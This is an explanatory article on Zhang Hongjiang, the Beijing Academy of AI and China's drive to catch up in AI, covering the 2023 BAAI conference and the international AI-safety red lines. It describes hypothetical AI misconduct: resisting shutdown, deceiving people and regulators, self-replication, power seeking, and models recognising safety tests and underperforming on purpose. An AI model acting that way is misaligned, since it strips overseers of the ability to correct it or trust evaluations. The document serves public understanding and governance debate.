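# Zhang Hongjiang's case for AGI safety and China's drive to catch up in AI

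## Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI and Chinese AI before June 2023

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) is a Chinese computer scientist, former technology executive and venture investor. He is the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a state-backed non-profit research institute. He is among the Chinese technology figures who have said publicly that advanced AI could endanger humanity, and he has played a leading role in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that issue signed statements. In a September 2026 interview for Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, he said that AI may have crossed some red lines.

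Zhang also wants China at the frontier of AI. So do Chinese companies and officials, who prioritize closing the capability gap with the leading US developers (the "catch-up emphasis"). BAAI was part of that effort from early on. In 2021 its leaders were measuring their models against OpenAI's, and that year some of them began to discuss how people might lose control of such systems.

### Career

Zhang researched ways to analyse, search and browse images and video by computer, a field called multimedia computing. He took a doctorate in electrical engineering at the Technical University of Denmark in 1991 and worked at the Institute of Systems Science in Singapore. He joined HP Labs in Silicon Valley in 1995 and returned to China in 1999 to help set up Microsoft's business there, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), an article by a pseudonymous writer on Chinese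 AI policy. He was one of about a dozen co-founders of Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, and rose to chief technology officer of Microsoft's Asia-Pacific research and development group.

In 2011 he left to become chief executive of Kingsoft, a Chinese software company, where he also founded and ran the cloud-computing business Kingsoft Cloud. He retired from both posts at the end of 2016. Since 2017 he has been a partner at Source Code Capital, a Beijing venture firm that has invested in ByteDance, Meituan and the carmaker Li Auto. As a partner he gains when Chinese technology companies do well, so his later warnings are hard to attribute to hostility towards the industry.

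Zhang led the project that grew into BAAI, and he was its chairman in June 2021. The chairman today is Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), a Peking University computer scientist who had been the institute's director since it opened. The date of the handover is not entirely clear. SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a speaker profile from a Singapore AI conference that December, has "Chairman" in its heading, but its text lists him as chairman of the academic advisory committee. Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) gives him the same advisory title in March 2024. Wang Zhongyuan replaced Huang as director in February 2024, according to labindex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, and Huang most likely became chairman at about that time. By May 2024, conference programmes listed Zhang as "Founding Chairman".

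### BAAI and the WuDao models

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology convention in Beijing, which China's science minister and the city's mayor attended. Deng (2018) wrote in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* that the city government and Haidian district directed and supported it. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing party committee also sponsor it, as Ding and Xiao (2023) note in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a study of 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022.

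The arrangement was unusual because the Chinese state usually funds science through research grants. BAAI brought together scholars from Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and leaders from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance, and funded or built large models directly. Huang later described BAAI's job as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do" (Brain-inspired Lab, Peking University, *Huang Tiejun*, 2025).

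According to Ding and Xiao, BAAI appears to be China's most ambitious initiative aimed explicitly at artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at or above human level, but Chinese usage is somewhat looser. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents in *China's Advanced AI Research* and concluded that the usual term, 通用人工智能, refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human level or exceed it. BAAI's aims were at the ambitious end of this range, as the survey found that it was working towards "strong artificial intelligence" and "super-brain" systems.

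Its method was scale. Researchers had observed that models improve predictably with more computing power, more training data and more parameters (the numbers that training sets), a pattern called a scaling law. The most striking demonstration at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that appeared in May 2020.

BAAI's models then followed OpenAI's by a few months. In December 2020 BAAI and Tsinghua released Wen Yuan, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, which Ding and Xiao list as China's first large pre-trained model. In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, which generates images from written descriptions, and by late May BAAI, Tsinghua and Alibaba had a counterpart, CogView. BAAI grouped its work under the name WuDao (悟道) and in March 2021 unveiled four models as WuDao 1.0. According to Synced (2021), one of them, Wen Lan, was trained on 50 million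 pairs of images and text, and another, Wen Hui, had 11.3 billion parameters and was meant to explore reasoning. More than a hundred researchers worked on the project.

WuDao 2.0 followed at BAAI's annual conference on 1 June 2021. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and 150 billion more than Google's largest comparable model. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported that BAAI positioned itself as "the OpenAI of China" and that its senior people could hardly talk for five minutes without mentioning OpenAI. Zhang told the conference that "the way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer". He compared a large model to a power plant that would take in data as fuel and run the AI applications of the future. *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021), in the state-run Global Times,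 reports that he more cautiously called large models a "plausible road map" to AGI, and that he also called them strategic infrastructure. In both versions he was describing a national capability that China ought to have.

WuDao 2.0 was less impressive than its size suggested, and Ding and Xiao call it "overhyped". It was a family of separate models, although press reports had implied that a single system could do everything from writing text to predicting protein shapes. No paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders could not assess it properly. The parameter count was also a poor basis for comparison with models such as GPT-3, which uses all of its parameters for every piece of input. BAAI had trained WuDao with a "mixture of experts" design, which passes each piece of input through only a few of the model's many sub-networks and leaves most of the parameters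 unused.

Computing power is a better measure of where Chinese developers stood. The usual unit is the petaFLOP/s-day, a quadrillion calculations per second sustained for a day, and training GPT-3 took about 3,650 of them. In April 2021, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei built PanGu-α, which had more parameters than GPT-3, but its team stopped training early, after 796 petaFLOP/s-days, roughly a fifth of GPT-3's total. Ding and Xiao count it among the models whose performance suffered from a shortage of computing power. The server maker Inspur passed GPT-3's total with Yuan 1.0, which used 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, in October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

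The wish to keep pace also harmed BAAI itself. In 2021 scholars at Stanford University led a long and influential review of large models. BAAI presumably meant its own 200-page review, which had nearly a hundred co-authors, as a response. In April 2022 it emerged that more than ten sections of BAAI's review contained plagiarism. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had handed the writing to graduate students, giving them as little as a week for a section.

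### AGI safety around BAAI in 2021

In the year of the WuDao launches, Zhang and Huang both endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, a book about alignment by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend.

Russell starts from the usual way of building AI, in which developers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. A capable enough machine will pursue that objective even where it leaves out something people care about. It will also have a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. That is one route to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and must learn it from their behaviour. If someone reaches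 for the off switch, such a machine has evidence that it was about to do something unwanted, and so has a reason to allow the shutdown. The book's publisher, Penguin Random House (2020), summarises it as arguing that conflict between humans and machines is avoidable, but only if researchers rethink AI from the ground up.

Zhang also discussed the book and the safety of AGI with Russell in 2021, at one of China's leading AI conferences. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the public statements of three Chinese researchers, acknowledges that some experts may talk about safety mainly to place themselves among the world's farsighted technologists. It suggests that this is more likely the more recent and the less substantive their engagement is. Zhang's engagement was early, since he was discussing the subject before ChatGPT existed and before the wave of Western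 alarm in 2023. But there was not yet much substance to it. Endorsing the book did not commit him to a research programme, and WuDao was a bet on enlarging the existing kind of model, which is close to the opposite of rethinking AI from the ground up.

Huang had thought about the subject for longer. In a 2015 article he argued that there was no fundamental obstacle to a machine "superbrain" that would match or surpass the human one. He was mostly hopeful, but conceded that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six co-authors, among them Gao Wen (高文), published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of the topic. The paper traces the danger to models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that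 might escape control. It proposes a better understanding of AI systems, work on alignment and control, and common standards for how developers design, train and secure them. Much of this came from abroad, including the survey of approaches to alignment, which was drawn from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper also acknowledges that AGI safety had received relatively little attention in China.

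*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* sharply criticizes the paper's argument. The paper uses "consciousness" both for the mental structure that lets people learn quickly, which AGI ought to have, and for whatever would lead a machine to evade human control. It recommends evolutionary algorithms (programs that generate many variants and keep the most successful) as a "feasible route" to giving AGI human values. A paragraph later, it says that recreating the human value system this way would be extremely difficult, and that the only way is to emulate a whole human brain.

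Huang, who co-wrote the paper with Gao, ran BAAI. Gao directed Pengcheng Lab, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen whose computers helped train PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, two Chinese language models with more parameters than GPT-3. Both men sat on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy. So the people in China writing about the risks of AGI in 2021 were largely the people trying to build it, and Zhang was in the same position. Few others had taken up the subject. Most Chinese safety researchers at the time worked on making models reliable and interpretable rather than on what goals a very capable system should have.

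### The catch-up emphasis up to spring 2023

China's official ambition predated these models and went beyond catching up. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a New Generation AI Development Plan that aimed to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030 and to gain a "first mover advantage" (先发优势). Hannas and colleagues take this phrase to imply a lead that keeps growing, because AI may one day produce better versions of itself. The officials who drafted it may have meant something more ordinary, such as getting to new markets and standards early. If the stronger reading is right, the plan sought an advantage from self-improvement, the property that most worries people concerned about loss of control, because a system that improves itself is harder to correct.

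Companies had taken up the goal by 2021. Huawei based a five-year investment plan on reaching general AI by 2030, with a self-improving "artificial superintelligence" to follow. DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, wanted its M6 model to become the world's leading AGI model. The heads of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a second state-backed institute in the capital, expected AGI to be the focus of international competition in AI over the coming decade.

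OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and did not offer its services in China. Ding and Xiao, writing in April 2023, found that the lack of access had caused anxiety in Chinese discussions that the country was "being blocked out of the generative AI revolution". The same discussions were full of pride in domestic models, and companies advertised their use of Chinese hardware. The advertising involved a good deal of wishful thinking, since only three of the 26 models came with an explicit statement that they had been trained without chips from the American company Nvidia.

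Chinese models were also much harder to access than ChatGPT was for users abroad. In January 2023 Ding and Xiao found only four that the public could apply to use. One was GLM-130B, which BAAI had built with Tsinghua and the start-up Zhipu AI and released in August 2022. It was nearly an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but applicants first had to state their background and intended use. Open weights let developers who are behind build on one another's work. They also make a release practically irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.

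Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had worked at Microsoft, founded the model developer 01.AI in March 2023. Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search company Sogou, set up Baichuan on 10 April with $50 million in seed capital and recruited people who had worked for him at Sogou.

Ding and Xiao found that half of the 26 projects they reviewed discussed ethics or governance, contrary to the common Western impression that Chinese developers ignored such questions. The issues Ding and Xiao list, however, are bias, misuse and the environmental impact of training, which are very different from Russell's worry about machines that people cannot switch off.

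Huang went further than most by signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The Institute published it in March 2023 in response to OpenAI's release that month of GPT-4, then the leading frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models at a given time). The letter called on all laboratories to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4. Signing it was a stronger public commitment than endorsing a book on its jacket, and there is no particular reason to doubt that Huang meant it. But the pause would have required little of BAAI, because a laboratory still working its way up to GPT-4's level could have observed it in full without stopping anything.

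## The June 2023 BAAI Conference with Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton

BAAI held its 2023 conference on 9 and 10 June in Zhongguancun, a technology district in western Beijing. More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part, some online, and AI risks and ethics were a particular focus, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. A forum on AI safety and alignment lasted the whole second day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, opened it, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, closed it. The programme in LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) included research on the safety of Chinese language models and the launch of the Chinese edition of *The Alignment Problem*, a book by the American writer Brian Christian. The forum took place two years after Huang and his co-authors had noted how little attention AGI safety received in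 China.

### WuDao 3.0 and the vice minister's speech

Wu Zhaohui (吴朝晖), a vice minister of science and technology, gave a keynote on the first morning of the conference. CSIS, an American think tank, later translated a Chinese news report of it as *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. Wu said that ChatGPT had hastened the era of general AI and was leading a new industrial revolution. He expected it to change content production, search and advertising, and thought that an advantage in computing power, algorithms and data might bring control over future development. He also expected "superintelligence" to emerge as human and machine intelligence combined, and described it as increasingly valuable and disruptive. Hinton used the same word the next day for something that might take control away from people.

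Huang then released WuDao 3.0, the successor to the models of 2021. According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton*, it consisted of the Aquila language models, with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, versions for conversation and for writing code, and a set of models for images and video. The larger Aquila had about a fiftieth of the parameters that BAAI had advertised for WuDao 2.0. This time BAAI advertised openness, calling Aquila the first open-source language model to handle both Chinese and English, allow commercial use and comply with Chinese data rules. China Policy was sceptical about the claim of compliance, because BAAI had not released the training data or said which rules it meant, and the data included internet sources such as Wikipedia.

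Huang argued that no single company or institution had a monopoly on large models, and that organisations and countries should build the underlying systems together. The principle is reasonable, though it would also benefit a laboratory that is behind its competitors.

The release also included FlagEval, a platform for testing models on 84,433 questions. Its framework covered accuracy, efficiency and robustness (roughly, whether a model still works when its inputs change). Robustness is the closest of these to safety, but a model could score well on all three and still deceive its users.

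### Altman's proposals

Altman spoke by video on the Saturday morning, to loud applause. According to Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), he said that AGI systems might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" within a decade and could eventually be more productive than some of the largest companies. He thought the benefits would be enormous, but that countries would have to manage the risks together. The previous month he had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

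He proposed two kinds of cooperation. In the first, countries would use an inclusive process to draw up international norms and standards that put the same guardrails on AGI everywhere. The second would build verifiable trust that developers were making increasingly powerful systems safely. He mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as an example of international cooperation to govern a dangerous technology.

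Verifiable trust is much harder to achieve than agreement on standards. Governments can agree on a standard without learning anything about each other's laboratories, but verifying that a developer follows it requires seeing what the developer is doing. Altman suggested a modest starting point, in which scientists would share technical advances in AGI safety more openly while respecting intellectual property. The exception for intellectual property probably covers much of what an inspector would most want to know, such as how a company trained its model and what the model can do.

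The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that geopolitical tension would make international rules hard to agree on, although cooperation might be possible in some areas. Altman addressed such doubts in his speech, saying that great powers had found ways to cooperate even in the most difficult times.

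Altman also asked for help. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) reported him saying that China had some of the best AI talent in the world and that solving alignment "requires the best minds from around the world". He described OpenAI's work on making GPT-4's answers fit human values better, and suggested research on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. The request was awkward because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. Chinese researchers who took it up would find it easier to study models like Aquila, which they could download and inspect.

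A question session followed the speech. Synced does not name the questioner, and LongPort's advance programme lists Zhang only as attending the forum, so these sources are not enough to attribute particular questions to him. The clearest theme in Altman's answers is whose preferences an AI system should follow. He said that understanding what users want in different countries and very different contexts would take much more input, and he hoped that Chinese and American researchers would work on safety together. This is a difficulty for his proposal of uniform guardrails, because countries that agree an AI system should do what people want may disagree about which people it should serve and which of their wants it should satisfy. Altman also said that day that OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models as part of its safety efforts, but gave no date and named no model.

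Later in the forum Stuart Russell, with whom Zhang had discussed AGI safety in 2021, talked with Andrew Yao (姚期智), a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) describes a conversation that was less comfortable for OpenAI. Russell worried most about the apparently unconstrained competition among technology companies, which had said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risks. Yao wanted a governance structure in place before AGI arrived or an arms race began. He also doubted that people should treat machines as neutral, because a machine's owners might be using it to change other people's behaviour.

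Altman had spoken mostly about what countries should do. If Russell was right, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would help only if it also bound companies, including OpenAI. Altman's record on supporting such limits was mixed. A few weeks earlier in London, he had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's proposed AI laws took effect.

### Hinton's "Two Paths to Intelligence"

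Hinton gave the closing talk that afternoon. Brown explains in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had announced in early May that he was leaving Google, partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He had given a lecture with the same title as his closing talk at Cambridge on 25 May.

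One of the two paths is the digital computer. According to the abstract of the Cambridge lecture (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023), engineers designed digital computers so that a person could tell them exactly what to do. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it lets physically different machines run exactly the same computation, so the software is separable from the hardware.

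The alternative is to give up that separation and let a system learn to exploit the quirks of a particular piece of analog hardware, somewhat as a brain does. Hinton calls this "mortal computation" because what the system has learned is useless on any other hardware and is lost when its own hardware fails. Such a system could use far less power. But backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, calculates how each connection contributed to an error by working backwards through the network, which requires an accurate model of the computation. Hinton had devised a substitute, the Forward-Forward algorithm, which makes two forward passes, one on real data and one on false data, and adjusts each layer to tell them apart. He reported good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images that are easy tests by the standards of large language models.

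Hinton had begun exploring analog computing to save energy, and the work led him to appreciate an advantage digital systems have over brains. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each study different data, then pool what they have learned by combining the changes to their parameters. A human teacher cannot copy connections from one brain into another and has to put the knowledge into words, which is slow and loses a great deal. A digital system can therefore take in vastly more experience than any person, even if a brain learns more from each example. Hinton concluded that systems more intelligent than people might arrive much sooner than he used to think.

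Hinton's greatest worry about such systems was deception. He expected bad actors to use them to manipulate voters and win wars, but he said a system that was good enough at deceiving people could be dangerous even without a malicious owner, because it could get people to do whatever it wanted. For example, it could get people to invade a building in Washington, without going there itself, by convincing them that they would be saving democracy. Keeping an AI system away from weapons and machinery therefore offers less protection than it seems to if the system can still talk to people. Hinton told the audience that he could not see how to prevent this. Deception later became the subject of one of the international red lines.

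Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the founder of the Future of Life Institute, had argued at the same conference for a possible countermeasure called mechanistic interpretability. This field tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. Researchers can measure every artificial neuron and connection, which they cannot do with a living brain. In principle, this would let them check a system's reasoning without trusting its answers. But the field was still young, and Hinton was worried about systems that might arrive soon.

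Hinton ended his talk by discussing whether people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. He said these systems might lack the aggressive, competitive goals of human beings and their relatives because they were built by people rather than shaped by evolution. He called this a fairly small advantage and remained nervous, because he knew of no case where a less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one "when the intelligence gap is big". Russell made a similar point that day about gorillas, which lost control of their future to humans.

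This last argument is weaker than the argument about deception. All the available cases involve animals that evolved to pursue their own survival, and in none of them did the less intelligent party design the more intelligent one. Hinton's own remark about evolution suggests that this difference could matter. Still, without examples, nobody can cite past experience as a reason for confidence, and developers would be relying on a design they had never tested against a mind much better than theirs.

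### LeCun's dissent and Huang's comparison

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had spoken by video the day before Hinton and disagreed with him about how close such systems were and how hard they would be to control. According to the rough transcript accompanying PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), LeCun said current AI was "nowhere near reaching human level intelligence". He said a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can learn to load a dishwasher in minutes. Language models had passed law exams, he argued, but because they had no experience of the physical world, they lacked most of what an infant learns in its first months about objects and gravity.

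He also had a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the errors are independent. Then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct about 37% of the time and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun thought the only remedy, short of redesigning the system, was to make *e* as small as possible. But the formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Later models that reason at length before answering often catch their errors and backtrack, so this part of his case looks weaker now than when he made it.

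LeCun's proposed replacement was a system that would plan by using a "world model" to predict the results of possible actions, scoring them with a cost function, and choosing the sequence with the lowest cost. Some costs would be safety guardrails that the system could not change. He said its designers could guarantee that it stayed within these guardrails because it would have to minimise those costs every time it acted. He expected such systems to have something like emotions and no desire to dominate anybody. He acknowledged that nobody had built the whole architecture or shown that it would work.

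This is an incomplete reply to Hinton. Guaranteeing that a machine will minimise a cost function makes it safe only if the function is well chosen, which is Russell's problem with fixed objectives. The machine would also be scoring its own predictions, so an action could satisfy every guardrail and still do harm if those predictions were wrong. LeCun did agree with the worried speakers about existing technology. He said there was basically no way to ensure that an ordinary language model's output was safe. BAAI had released several such models that same day.

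Huang offered a different kind of reassurance. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023), he said that people and AI are both "unpredictable intelligent systems", and that ethics, laws and regulations already manage people fairly well. The comparison is appealing for AI of roughly human ability, but laws restrain an individual partly because the rest of society is much stronger and can usually work out what that person has done. Society might have neither advantage over the kind of system Hinton was describing.

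### Zhang's interview with WIRED

Zhang told Knight (2023), whose article appeared in WIRED on 15 June, that Altman was "doing humankind a service" by touring the world to talk to governments and institutions. He said that AI researchers in China were also deeply concerned about the new capabilities emerging in AI, and pointed out that several Chinese scientists, including Huang, had signed the pause letter. BAAI had long concentrated on more immediate risks, but Zhang said that in light of the new developments it would "definitely have more efforts working on AI alignment". He added that the issue was tricky because "smarter models can actually make things safer".

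There was decent evidence for that claim in 2023. A weak model often does harm by misinterpreting a request or failing to detect that its answer is false, and a more capable model makes fewer such mistakes. Altman had told the conference that GPT-4's answers were better aligned with human values. His idea of using AI to supervise AI also requires models capable enough to find faults that people would miss.

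Hinton's argument concerns deception, a different sort of failure. A system that understands people well can serve them better, but it can also deceive them better. Whether greater intelligence makes it safer therefore depends on its goals, which intelligence alone does not determine. Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence that a more capable system is safe, because a system that could deceive its testers might behave just as well as a safe one. Using a smarter model as the supervisor only helps if people have some reason to trust it.

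So Zhang's claim is plausible for models that fail through incompetence, which probably caused most of the failures in the models he had seen by then. It is much less reliable for the systems Hinton was worried about. The distinction matters for someone in Zhang's position because, if smarter models were safer in general, a Chinese laboratory could catch up with OpenAI and count that as safety work. Zhang did not make that argument in the interview, and he also expected to need more alignment research.

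## The international statements and the five red lines, from October 2023

Zhang signed the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety four months after he told WIRED that BAAI would put more effort into alignment. BAAI then co-hosted the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, where the participants agreed on five red lines, kinds of AI behaviour or use that nobody should allow. Zhang signed that statement too, and repeated its warning to Chinese audiences the same month.

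### The dialogues and their signatories

Four scientists convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, and Ya-Qin Zhang (张亚勤), a former president of Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from Russell's research centre, CHAI, a "Prof. Zhang" calls for heavy investment in safety. This is probably Ya-Qin Zhang, not Zhang Hongjiang. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the research organisation FAR.AI's website.

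At each dialogue, scientists and governance experts meet for a few days, agree on a text and sign it. They usually also try to present it to people with power. In Beijing they spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. That is encouraging, but an official risks very little by expressing enthusiasm at a private meeting.

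| Meeting | Dates | Main subject | Zhang Hongjiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Coordinated safety research and regulation | Signed |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines | Signed |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | Signed |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Not among the signatories |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Unclear |

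The signatures for the first four meetings come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Zhang's absence from the Shanghai list does not mean that he stayed away or disagreed, since only some of the participants at Oxford signed, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four conveners and mentions "numerous other prominent AI researchers", so it does not show whether Zhang took part.

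The Oxford signatories published their statement on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They called for mandatory registration and outside audits of advanced models, procedures for shutting down unsafe ones immediately, and more spending on safety (IDAIS, 2023). Bengio said developers should show that their approach was safe before training a system, and Russell added that those who could not should not be able to build it.

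The Beijing signatories in March 2024 included several people who were building large models. Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan signed for BAAI alongside Zhang, as did Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was on the list, although an Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, signed in Venice that September. So the developers who endorsed the red lines in Beijing were mostly the ones trying to catch up.

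### The five red lines

The Beijing text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), opens by warning that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". The signatories recalled that scientists and governments had coordinated during the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe, and proposed the red lines as a way to coordinate again. They called the list non-exhaustive and planned to add to it at later meetings.

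The red line on autonomous replication or improvement rules out any system that could copy or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and help. Copying includes creating a new system of similar or greater ability, so the rule also covers a model that trains its own successor. Because both approval and help are required, a system that did all the work itself would, on a strict reading, cross the line even if managers had approved every step.

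The line on power seeking is shorter and much vaguer: no system should take actions that "unduly" increase its power and influence. An AI agent that asks for access to another database to finish its task gains a little power, and the signatories give no way to tell when such a gain becomes undue.

Under the red line on weapons, no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. This rule is mainly about misuse, since a completely obedient system could cross it by helping the wrong person.

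The cyberattack line rules out systems that can carry out attacks autonomously and cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The wording does not cover an attack in which a criminal directs an AI system through every step, though the victims might lose just as much.

The red line on deception covers only systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about their likelihood or ability to cross the other four lines. A chatbot that flatters its users does not violate it. The line protects enforcement of the others, since a regulator cannot hold a system to the line on cyberattacks if the system can hide that it is capable of them.

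The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is *able* to do, so a model could cross one of them in a laboratory without hurting anybody. Zhang's statement in September 2026 that AI may have crossed some red lines therefore did not necessarily mean that a disaster had happened.

### Which lines people can test

The weapons and cyberattack lines are the easiest to test, because evaluators can measure performance on relevant tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, states that AI agents have reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. For biology, researchers can compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. The London signatories cite such controlled studies, in which AI gave substantial help with writing virology protocols. They also report that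 by mid-2025 AI could assist non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. Neither result settles whether a model has crossed the line, because evaluators must still decide how much help is "substantial", and making a working weapon takes more than a good protocol.

Testers can check for self-replication by giving a model the necessary tools on an isolated server and seeing whether it copies itself. Self-improvement is harder to judge because it depends partly on what a laboratory's staff approved and how much they contributed. Whether a system has crossed the red line on power seeking is almost entirely a matter of judgement until "unduly" is defined.

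A deception test can catch a system misleading its evaluators, but a clean result is weak evidence that the system is honest. Fattahi notes that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real use. This also weakens the tests for the other red lines, because a model that recognises a test of its hacking skills could do badly on purpose.

### Keeping systems behind the lines

The signatories wanted governments to start immediately with a domestic register of models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. The register would let a government see the most advanced AI within its borders and give it ways to stop the distribution or operation of dangerous models. National regulators would then adopt matching requirements. An international audit would check each country's rules against the global standard, and a country that fell short would lose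 access to global markets for its AI. In the longer run, the signatories wanted multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, which would also make sure the benefits of AGI were widely shared.

Market access is an incentive for a company that sells abroad, but a weaker one where a market is already closed. OpenAI did not offer its services in China, so a Chinese threat to exclude it would have achieved little. The scheme also depends on the United States and China, the two countries with the most to hide from each other, both accepting the audit.

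The signatories said developers should have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They wanted tests for each line to be developed before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing it. They recommended red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), automated evaluation under human oversight, and exchanges of visiting researchers. They called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

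The signatures bind no company or state. Zhang Peng signed as the head of Zhipu, but the text does not commit Zhipu to anything, and it sets no deadlines or penalties. Its value is probably in giving Chinese and Western scientists a common list that they could take to their governments, as Zhang Hongjiang did within two weeks.

### The China Development Forum speech

On 24 March 2024, Zhang spoke at the China Development Forum in Beijing, an annual conference hosted by the State Council's research centre. According to Liu Changjie's (2024) summary for the China Development Research Foundation, most of the speech was enthusiastic about AI. Zhang described a robot that, when asked to pick the extinct animal from a pile of toys, works out that it should take the dinosaur. He called large models a new operating system and said that internet platforms that failed to build them would not remain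 platform companies.

He also proposed a "new Moore's law", in which models advance by a generation every one to two years, the cost of training falls to a quarter every 18 months, and the cost of running a model falls to a tenth every four months. At those rates, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in three years, and running a model would become a thousand times cheaper in one year. Zhang presented these figures as good news for the spread of AI, but they are a problem for the register he had just endorsed. To the extent that training gets cheaper because developers need less computing power for the same result, dangerous models will fall below any fixed threshold of computing power.

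He then said that developing AGI would bring risks, possibly including human extinction. He cited Hinton's conclusion that digital systems learn more efficiently than biological ones because they can share what they have learned, and inferred that AGI would soon surpass people in every respect. He pictured human learning as a nearly flat line and machines' learning as an exponential curve. Once the curve crosses the line, he argued, machines will also take the new jobs that replace the old ones. He feared unemployment less than a system that could improve itself, which he said would pose the deepest danger.

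The two curves illustrate the worry but give little evidence for it. Nobody has a common scale on which to plot human and machine learning, and an exponential trend can flatten out. Faster learning also does not by itself make a system harm people. That conclusion needs a further argument about the system's goals or about who is using it. Hinton had supplied part of that argument in 2023 when he warned about deception, but in Liu's summary, Zhang moves straight from self-improvement to danger.

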